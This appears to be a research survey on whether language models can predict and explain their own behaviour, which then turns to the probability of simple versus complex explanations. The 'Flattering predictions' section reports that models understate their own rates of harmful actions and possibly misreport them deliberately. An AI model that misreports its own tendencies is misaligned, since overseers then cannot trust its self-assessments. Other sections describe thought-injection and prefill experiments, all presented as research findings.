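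For a stated probability r and a measured rate g, the score is 1 − (r − g)². In the programming case, the score is 1 − 0.72² = 0.48. A model can get a high raw score without any self-knowledge. For example, if edits change its answer only 5% of the time, it can score 0.95 on the first task by always saying "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that doesn't depend on the individual question. The rule gives the most common answer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, and the average rate on probability tasks. They call the difference the model's skill.

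The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compared this with a maximum of 1, which no model could get near. Always stating the average rate loses at most 0.25 points per question, so skill on the four probability tasks cannot exceed 0.25. The limits are 0.5 for the yes-or-no task, 0.67 for the two multiple-choice tasks, and 1 for the two writing tasks, where the simple rule scores zero. The nine limits average about 0.54. DeepSeek's skill was still low, but at least a quarter of what was possible.

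More capable models did not reliably do better. On the yes-or-no task, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several leading ones. Extended reasoning helped some model families and hurt others.

One failure involved a simple math problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so together they weigh 623 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. With the note, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 622 in all ten runs, GPT-5.5 in nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. But when the researchers showed the models both versions and asked whether their answers would differ, all three predicted that they would ignore the note and give the same answer.

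All three models made the same prediction for much the same reason, that the note contradicts the problem. The prediction counted as correct for Claude, because most of its answers stayed the same, and as wrong for the other two. The models seem to have predicted how a careful solver would respond, which happened to match what Claude usually did.

### Training a model to predict itself

Zeng and colleagues then tried to train this ability. They drew prompts from about 100 public datasets that the benchmark does not use. A second language model proposed edits meant either to change the first model's answer or to keep it the same. The first model answered both the original and edited prompts, and the researchers used its answers to determine the correct predictions for training. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for predicting its own behavior accurately.

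Reinforcement learning on all the tasks together raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The same method worked on smaller and larger versions of Qwen3. Training on one task often helped with others, though unevenly, whereas the gains from SFT on the same data collapsed on other kinds of question. Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning may come from better formatting, since the training gave a bonus for readable replies and the benchmark gives unreadable ones the lowest score.

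If training had given a model access to its own decision process, it should predict its own behavior better than another model can. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having trained models predict each other's behavior. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. When the researchers paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, the models were better at predicting their own behavior on one task, but there was no consistent pattern. They conclude that their training improves predictions of behavior without necessarily teaching introspection.

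*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a related problem it calls causal bypass, in which a model learns to report accurately on an internal signal even though its reports don't depend on that signal. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning scored well on such reports but failed tests in which the researchers intervened on the model. According to the paper, studies that train self-modeling, including the one by Zeng and colleagues, cannot rule out the same flaw.

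### Does a model predict itself better than others do?

Two other studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers to this question. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that models have privileged access to their own behavior, meaning that they know things about it that an outsider could not. They tested models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash on four tasks:

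- The model predicts a particular word of its reply to a prompt, anywhere from the first to the tenth.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning about it.
- It sees one of its own replies and picks the question that produced it from a set of five similar questions.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model tries to guess the word.

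The models had to predict immediately, so that they could not write out a trial reply first. Naphade and colleagues compared each model's score on its own behavior with the average score of other models predicting that same behavior. Models scored higher on their own behavior, with a p-value of 0.021, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage.

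In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about broader tendencies, such as how often they give in to pressure or break rules. They used nine behavioral tests and 12 model setups, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects, separately for each exam subject. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model scores zero if it makes the same prediction for every subject, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it was asked about itself without seeing the questions and claimed that it would never give in.

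The table shows average correlations over all nine tests, except that the two rows that use measured history cover eight.

| Who predicts, and about whom | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behavior in other conditions | 0.19 |
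| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The model's measured behavior in other conditions | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself (averaged) | The exact test items | 0.35 |

More information helped the models, but asking them about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did not. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. An outside analyst also made better use of a model's record than the model did.

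The 0.35 in the last row overstates how well other models did, because averaging several predictions removes some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison matches each model's answers with its own behavior and then with the behavior of every other model. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models, so the answers fit the model that gave them hardly better than they fit the others.

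These results would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, since a model would then have nothing specific to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation belonged to the individual model. The share was only about 4% on a test of general ability, where models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% on tests of whether agents break the policies they are supposed to follow. On the two policy tests, questions about the model itself gave higher correlations (0.11 and 0.22) than questions about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But the other models' averaged answers had correlations of 0.24 and 0.21, which are higher than the model's own on the first test and about the same on the second.

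Some evidence suggests that models have slightly more information about their own behavior than this. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact items still correlated weakly (0.12) with its own behavior. They note that reading the items well could also produce such a correlation.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies test different kinds of self-knowledge. When a model predicts the third word of its reply, it processes the prompt with the same network that would write the reply, so it may already be computing something close to the answer. Another model has to predict the output of a different network. Similarly, a model may be good at guessing a word from its own clues because the copy that writes the clues and the copy that guesses make the same associations. Neither task requires a general idea of how the model tends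 to behave.

By contrast, a tendency such as giving in to objections on law questions shows up only over many conversations, which a model does not run when it answers a question about the tendency. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the rate is therefore not represented anywhere in the computation, and that the model relies instead on what it has learned about AI assistants. Their training results are consistent with this. Four models trained on records of their own behavior got better at the specific kind of prediction in the training data. Training on single prompts helped them predict their responses to single prompts but not their broader tendencies. The training also changed the models' behavior, so some of their predictions described how they had behaved before training.

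The studies also used different controls. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with the average of other models, which weaker predictors can pull down. Blandfort and Pawar, unlike Naphade and colleagues, asked what an AI model in general would do, and the answers accounted for most of what seemed to be self-knowledge in their tests. Model quality is less likely to explain the different results, because the frontier models in Blandfort and Pawar's study were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves.

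Of Naphade and colleagues' results, those on ethical dilemmas are the hardest to explain as a simple preview of the next words. The researchers compared GPT-5.2's predictions of its choices with the choices it made after reasoning and those it made when it had to answer at once. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices, so GPT-5.2 could predict, at least in part, how reasoning would change its answers. However, this comparison doesn't show that the predictions relied on information specific to GPT-5.2, since it may have based them on how AI models in general respond to a dilemma after reasoning.

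Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how a model could learn to predict itself without being trained to. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer each of 500 prompts with a randomly assigned word, then asked it what its first word would be in reply to each prompt. It often gave the assigned word, although its training had not included this question. The test allowed only the 50 words used in training, so the model may simply have associated each prompt with a word and repeated that word regardless of the question.

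Zeng and colleagues also used single prompts, but they found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, so their results fall between the two. Seeing the prompt evidently isn't enough to give a model that advantage. Claude could see the programming exercise when it estimated 0.92, but the reason it stated was about what programmers usually do.

### Flattering predictions

Models consistently predicted less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two kinds of question on six tests where a high rate means harmful behavior. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were lower by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a model that expected 40% of AI agents to misuse a tool might put its own chance at 25%. When the models had the exact test items, the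 difference shrank to 0.09.

On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction, so the lower predictions of harmful behavior do not reflect a general habit of giving low numbers. The lower predictions were not more accurate either. From a description alone, the models understated their harmful behavior by 0.19 on average, and by 0.42 on PropensityBench, a test of whether agents take unsafe actions. Asking about AI agents in general removed most of the understatement. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final test results, so it deserves less weight than their planned analyses. However, they had predicted in advance that the models would understate harmful behavior, and the final test confirmed it.

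The cause is unclear. A model may have learned that a good assistant denies such behavior, or it may have an accurate picture of other AI systems and wrongly assume that it is better. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting. A developer who wants to know how often a model will cause harm would get a less biased, though still not very accurate, estimate by asking it about AI agents in general.

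### Words placed in a model's mouth

A model can also say whether it meant to write something that appears in its own turn. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models in experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, it typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

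The model could get this right in two ways. It could work out again what it would have said and notice that "bread" is unlikely, or it could refer back to what it computed about its reply before the word appeared. To find out which it does, Lindsey recorded a pattern of activations that represents the concept of bread and added it while the model processed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 became more willing to accept the word as its own. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind, and in one case then backed away from its explanation as too strange.

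Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had a smaller effect. Adding the right pattern later, when he asked whether the word was intended, had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and 4, and weaker in other Claude models.

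In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they detected one. Under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They made no false reports when he injected nothing, so by this measure they had some real ability to detect injected thoughts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model that detects an injection may only be noticing that something is unusual. They added a condition that pushed the model toward a concept through the prompt alone, with no injection. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. They also re-examined tests in which models learn to predict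 labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so those tests do not show that models have special access to their internal states.

The objection applies less directly to the words the model disowned, because the unusual word was in the conversation in every condition. Still, adding the concept of bread may have made "bread" seem a more natural reply to the sentence without the model drawing on anything like an intention.

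A later study raises a similar doubt. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and describe it, but started the reply with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written the opening. In five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the stored activations for the original request with those from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

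The reverse also worked. When Llama chose its own topic, swapping in activations from a question about another topic could make it describe its own words as prefilled. This happened in all eight areas the researchers tried, for at least one timing of the swap in each. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its reply with a stored intention. But the swapped activations also encode the question, so the model could get the same result by checking whether the reply fits the question. For example, a reply about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. The first test is better evidence that Llama had information about what it would have chosen, because haggis is a good answer to a request for any food.

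Leading models recognize inserted text only some of the time. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that went against a model's stable preferences on harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions and never flagged its own text. In more realistic tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, and formatting left by the software also affected their answers. Models' failure to recognize inserted text helps explain why those tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave higher ratings to answers that the researchers had written into the models' turns.

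### What made the model answer as it did?

A model can recognize an inserted word without knowing why it wrote the rest of the text. To test a model's explanations, researchers need an independent way to find the cause of its output. Zeng and colleagues find it by removing parts of the prompt. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 has to calculate how many hours two people need to assemble a 360-piece puzzle at a combined rate of six pieces per minute. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude did not follow that instruction and correctly answered 1 in all five runs.

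Removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed none of Claude's answers, while removing the request for hours changed all five, because Claude then usually answered 60, the number of minutes. Yet when the researchers asked which part had the most influence, Claude chose the instruction, which looked as if it ought to matter. Six leading models averaged 0.81 on this task, so such mistakes are not the rule. However, this is a raw score, and always picking the most common answer would also earn some of it.

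Another method is to put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the model gives that answer only when the hint is present, the hint changed its answer, and researchers can check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often leave out a hint they have used. According to Zeng and colleagues, the wider evidence on whether explanations reflect what produced an answer is mixed to negative.

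The note about Alex's weight acted as such a hint, but the models mentioned it in their reasoning. In the examples that Zeng and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 and Gemini both wrote that the recorded weight conflicted with the problem and that they would use the recorded weight. In a separate conversation, both predicted that the note would make no difference. Reasoning written during a task can therefore reveal a cause that the model fails to predict when asked separately.

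Researchers have also trained models to make choices for known reasons, then tested whether the models could report those reasons. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of imaginary people, who each gave random weights to the options' features. When asked how much each feature counted, the models gave weights that correlated with the true ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Since the true weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from general knowledge.

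A further experiment used choices that the training had not covered, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, would prefer. The researchers estimated the weights from 100 choices for each of 100 characters. At first, the models' reports correlated with these estimates at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After the models were trained to report the planted weights, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70. This test is less strict than the one with random weights, because a good general idea of Valjean's tastes could produce both the choices and a matching report. A useful control would be to adapt Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general and ask what most models would choose for him.

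A model can apparently learn to report planted preferences without being trained to report them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models trained only to make decisions for fictional characters. As training continued, some came to describe the preferences accurately. In those models, the parts of the network that influenced decisions overlapped more with the parts that influenced reports. If this pattern holds outside the experiment, measuring the overlap could help identify reliable explanations even when nobody knows the true cause of a decision.

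### Probabilities for explanations

The right confidence in an explanation may be well below 100% even when a cause is known. In another of Zeng and colleagues' programming cases, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the largest number in a list. It used an explicit loop in two of five programs. When the prompt also asked for variables named for_, while_ and range_, it used a loop in all five. If these are the true rates, the model would have written a loop 40% of the time without the requested names. Asked whether a particular program has a loop because of those names, a calibrated model should therefore give a probability of about 60%.

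Early models did not express this kind of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023), the confidence models stated in their explanations was almost always 100%. A second measure of confidence, which did not rely on the model's own statement, tended to be higher for explanations that passed tests of faithfulness, meaning they seemed to reflect how the model reached its answer. One such test replaced important words with synonyms and checked whether the explanation changed to match. This measures consistency but does not establish what caused the answer.

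More recent evidence is somewhat better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helped other models predict its behavior. Explanations from leading proprietary models helped more when the model had stated high confidence, but smaller open models did not consistently show this pattern. The confidence ratings did not predict whether the answers were correct. But an explanation can help others predict a model without giving the cause of its answer, and ratings of high, medium or low are too coarse to test calibration.

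None of these studies asks a model for the probability that its explanation of a past output is right and scores that probability against a known cause, and a literature search found no other study that does. The closest is a task in which Zeng and colleagues ask how likely an edit is to change an answer, then score the stated probability against a measured causal effect. But in that task the model predicts what would happen if the prompt changed, rather than explaining an answer it has already given. The planted-weight experiments have known causes but no probabilities for the explanations, and Lindsey's models only had to say whether a word was intended.

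Zeng and colleagues' task about the parts of a prompt could provide such a test with a small change. The model would assign each of the three parts a probability of having had the most influence, instead of naming one, and researchers would compute a Brier score. They would need more than five runs per prompt, because in one of the existing multiple-choice cases the "correct" edit changed the answer in one run of five and the other two edits never changed it, so a single run decided which edit counted as the cause. Researchers would also have to decide which part to count as most influential when either of two parts is enough to produce the answer, because removing only one of them would change nothing.

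## When is a simpler explanation more probable?

When the facts do not settle which of two explanations is right, people often choose the simpler one. The medieval philosopher William of Occam, after whom Occam's razor is named, advised against multiplying entities beyond necessity. Isaac Newton agreed because he believed that "nature is pleased with simplicity" (Lombrozo, 2007, *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*). Probability theory offers better reasons than Newton's. An explanation can be less probable because it adds details, fits too many possible outcomes, or takes a long time to describe. People often treat these reasons as one, but they apply in different situations and can favor different explanations.

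### Added details

Suppose a train is late, and someone blames a signal failure. Someone else adds that the failure was at the junction, that water had got into a cable, and that an engineer had warned about it. If each detail has a probability of 0.7 given the signal failure and the details before it, the longer story has 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 of the probability of the shorter one. This follows from the conjunction rule:

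P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The rule still holds after new evidence. If an inspector finds a wet cable, the explanation involving water becomes more probable, but so does the signal failure, which remains at least as probable as the failure and the water together. Adding a detail lowers an explanation's probability more when the detail is less certain. Ten details that are each 99% certain, given the rest, lower it less than one that is 70% certain.

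The conjunction rule only compares a story with a shorter version of itself. It cannot rank a signal failure against a flat battery and a missing driver, because neither explanation contains the other. To compare such rivals, one can use Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence given one) / P(evidence given the other)

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or both the wings and the engine did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the single failure is 1,000 times as probable as the double one. Either explanation would make a crash certain, so the crash itself doesn't change the odds. But suppose black smoke came out of the engine beforehand. If the crash and smoke together have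 a probability of 1 in 10,000 given a landing failure and are certain given the double failure, the odds become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, so the more complex explanation is ten times as probable.

A simple explanation can also be less probable when both explanations fit the evidence perfectly, if the causes in the complex one are common. In one of Lombrozo's experiments, 50 of 750 imaginary aliens had a disease that causes two symptoms. Two other diseases, which each cause one of the symptoms, affected 610 and 620 of the aliens. If those two diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is about ten times as probable as the single disease.

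### Flexible hypotheses

A hypothesis that can fit almost any result gives each particular result a low probability. Suppose someone takes a coin from one of two boxes and tosses it ten times. The first box contains only fair coins, and the second contains coins with every possible bias in equal numbers.

A fair coin gives five heads in ten tosses with probability 252/1,024, or 0.246. For a coin from the mixed box, the probability is an average over all the biases the coin might have, which comes to 1/11, or 0.091, for every number of heads from zero to ten. The table shows the probabilities for both boxes and for the single bias that best fits each result.

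| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Best-fitting bias | Chance the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.246 | 73% |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | 0.267 | 56% |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.302 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.387 | 10% |

The last column assumes that the two boxes were equally likely at the start. Seven heads slightly favor the fair coin, although a bias of 0.7 would fit them much better. Most coins in the mixed box have other biases, and many of them would rarely produce seven heads. Someone who looked only at the best fit would never prefer the fair coin, because some bias always fits at least as well.

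The size of the penalty depends on how widely the hypothesis spreads its predictions. If the mixed box held only coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6, it would give five heads a probability of 0.230, almost as high as the fair coin's. A flexible explanation can also be short. "He was under stress" fits nearly anything a person might do, while a story with three causes may predict exactly what he did.

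The boxes matter because they make the two hypotheses mutually exclusive. If "unknown bias" meant that the coin has some bias or none, it would include the fair coin, so by the conjunction rule it could never be less probable than the fair-coin hypothesis.

### Short descriptions

One can also favor simple explanations before seeing any evidence, by giving those with shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. A common method is to halve the prior for each extra bit of length, so an explanation whose description is ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. One measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing described. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* lists it among several formal definitions of simplicity, along with counting a model's parameters.

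Lombrozo describes several such methods, including the "Bayesian Occam's razor", as assigning simpler hypotheses a higher prior. But that name usually refers to the effect in the coin example, where the priors were equal and the fair coin gained only from its sharper predictions. That effect doesn't require the extra assumption that hypotheses with shorter descriptions are more probable a priori.

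One argument partly supports the idea that simpler explanations are more probable. The number of possible explanations is unlimited, but only a limited number are short. Since the probabilities of all explanations must add up to 1, very long ones must on average have very low probabilities. However, this doesn't show that any particular short explanation is more probable than a particular long one.

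An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a hospital's records use 4 bits for "flu" and 12 bits for "a cold and food poisoning". Halving the prior for each bit would favor flu by 256 to 1. If another hospital also had a 4-bit code for the combination, the preference would disappear there. A hospital that wants compact records will give short codes to common diagnoses, so a short code will be a sign of a probable diagnosis. But the doctors could get the same information directly by looking up how common each diagnosis is.

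For general-purpose programming languages, the difference in description length is at most the length of the program needed to translate between them. This limit makes the choice of language unimportant for very large bodies of data, but it helps little in choosing between two short explanations, because the translation program may be longer than both.

### Why details make a story convincing

People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a part of it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most students judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement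 than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this error because they judge how closely Linda resembles each description and treat the resemblance as a probability. When the problem described her only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The researchers also tried several ways to make the error easier to notice.

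| Version of the Linda problem | Participants | Rated the detailed statement higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 students | 85 |
| Rate the probability of each | 119 students | 82 |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 students | 57 |
| Choose one to bet on | 60 students | 56 |
| Rate the probability of each | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36 |

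Experts also made this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, for example after a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. In another experiment, 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of events in the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group's average was 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break.

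The main objection is that people may have understood the question differently than intended. If "bank teller" in a list next to "feminist bank teller" means a bank teller who isn't a feminist, choosing the feminist isn't a mistake. Errors fell from 82% to 57% with the "whether or not" wording, which rules out this reading, so misreading may explain some of them. It can hardly explain the physicians' errors, because 60 of 62 said, when asked, that they had taken a symptom to be one of those the patient might have, not the only one.

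The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters who judged the diplomatic break never saw the version with the invasion, so they had no reason to read the question as "a break but no invasion". A disadvantage of using separate groups is that no single forecaster gave two contradictory numbers, and those asked only about the break may not have thought of Poland.

Perhaps people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet without using the word. They would roll a die with four green and two red faces 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could appear only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which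 looked more typical of a mostly green die.

Another possibility is that people prefer the more informative answer. In conversation, "feminist bank teller" gives a listener more information about Linda, with slightly less certainty. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this preference may make the error more tempting, but they argue that it can't explain the same error in bets or numerical estimates.

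People make this error much less often when they count cases. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure. When they estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made the error, and 11% did if they first estimated how many were over 55. Thinking of a hundred actual men probably makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first. Some psychologists attribute the improvement to the ambiguity of the word "probability", but neither version of the question used that word.

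Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the percentages do not show how often people make it in daily life.

### Unpacking an explanation

Splitting an event into its possible causes shouldn't change its probability. "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" covers exactly the same deaths as "a natural cause". Yet people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

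support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Unpacking a description, which means listing the possibilities within it, tends to increase its support because it reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook. Suppose a mechanic gives "the pump failed" a support of 3 and "something else went wrong" a support of 2. Her probability that the pump failed is then 3/5 = 60%. If someone replaces "something else went wrong" with "a blocked pipe, a faulty valve or another fault", and she gives these supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, her probability for the pump drops to 3/6.5 = 46%, even though she has learned nothing new about the machine.

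The theory predicts that probability judgments will add up to 100% for two exhaustive alternatives, but to more than 100% when people judge each of three or more alternatives separately against all the rest. Tversky and Koehler report evidence for both predictions. People might take a listed possibility as a hint that it is likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the person's own phone number. A digit picked this way can't be a hint, but the estimates still added up to more than 100%.

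A simple explanation that names a single cause therefore seems more probable when all its rivals are lumped together as "something else" than when they are listed. This effect of unpacking was weaker when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, as was the conjunction fallacy.

### One cause or two

Lombrozo asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two others caused one each. When they were told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% of students chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice is reasonable if all three diseases are about equally rare.

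In Lombrozo's main experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. She varied the numbers so that the single disease ranged from 15 times as probable as the pair to a tenth as probable. Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less probable, but 67% still chose it when the pair was twice as probable, and 39% did when the pair was ten times as probable. Lombrozo calculates that the students as a group behaved as if they had favored the single disease by about 4 to 1 before seeing the numbers.

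This figure comes from the share of students who chose each answer, since no student stated a probability. A group in which some students always prefer one cause and others do the calculation could produce similar results. The answers also depended on how much calculation the problem required. In a version where the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease, 61% chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told a new group how many aliens had both diseases, 17% chose it. When she asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, without saying how many aliens had both diseases, 46% chose it.

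Choosing a simple explanation may also distort how people remember the evidence. In another experiment, 108 students watched slides of aliens, some with a disease and some without, and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, compared with 8% for those who had chosen the pair. The true figure was about 7%. The two groups' estimates for the other two diseases showed no such difference, so a generally poor memory for numbers doesn't explain the overestimate.

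### When people prefer more causes

Johnson and colleagues suspected that people judge simpler explanations to be more probable in advance, but more complex ones to fit the evidence better. They told participants about elves with invented diseases. As before, one disease could cause two symptoms, and two other diseases could each cause one of them. Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or the pair. Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair), the first group averaged −2.19 and the second 1.41.

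Nothing in the problem showed that the pair fit better, so the second preference rested on an assumption people already held. That assumption is often reasonable outside the experiment, as with the smoke from the plane's engine. It may also explain why uncertainty about causes weakens the preference for simplicity. When diseases always caused their symptoms, the average rating of the explanations was −3.81. When they caused them only sometimes, it was between −3.00 and −2.48, although Johnson and colleagues had chosen the numbers so that both explanations fit about equally well.

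People's preference for simpler explanations also depends on the subject. For physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, people thought one cause more probable in advance (−1.11) but thought neither explanation fit better (0.10). For social systems such as a volleyball team's teamwork, they had no preference in advance (0.08) but thought two causes fit better (1.00). When asked for the most likely explanation in a further experiment, people still favored one cause in every subject, though less strongly in social cases.

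The preference can also reverse when the causes are connected differently. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults on three arrangements of causes and effects. The adults strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain, as in the alien and elf problems. They modestly preferred one cause to two that together produced a single effect, and in the third arrangement they preferred the more complex explanation.

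## How well do models assign probabilities to rival explanations?

Suppose a pump has lost pressure. A mechanic has to think of possible causes, such as a worn bearing, a cracked impeller or a clogged intake, then judge which is most likely and how likely each one is. These are separate abilities. She might correctly pick the bearing but be 95% sure of it when the evidence supports only 60%. Or she might weigh two causes carefully but never think of the third, which is the real one.

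Abduction is reasoning from observations to an explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) distinguishes weak abduction, which only produces a hypothesis, from strong abduction, which infers the best one. A model can do both without stating a probability, and most tests of language models don't require one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that existing benchmarks do too little to distinguish producing hypotheses from selecting them, and adds that training rarely targets a model's uncertainty about them.

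### Finding the simplest explanation

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models can find the simplest explanation for a set of observations. Its problems use invented categories, so a model can't rely on what it has read about real ones. In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The expected explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which explains the same facts with three assumptions instead of one.

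A program creates each problem by building a tree of categories, hiding some of the statements about them, and generating observations from which a solver can recover the hidden statements. Taller trees make harder problems. The table gives average sizes for problems with several hidden statements.

| Height of the tree | Known facts | Observations | Hidden statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
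| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

Sun and Saparov scored the answers in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it exactly matches the hidden statements. The third score, quality, rewards hypotheses that each do a lot of work:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer)

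Each appearance of a hypothesis in the proofs of the observations counts as one use. Suppose the simplest answer has three hypotheses, each used three times, for an average of 3. If a model gives five hypotheses, used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, its average is 2 and its quality is 2/3, or about 0.67. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

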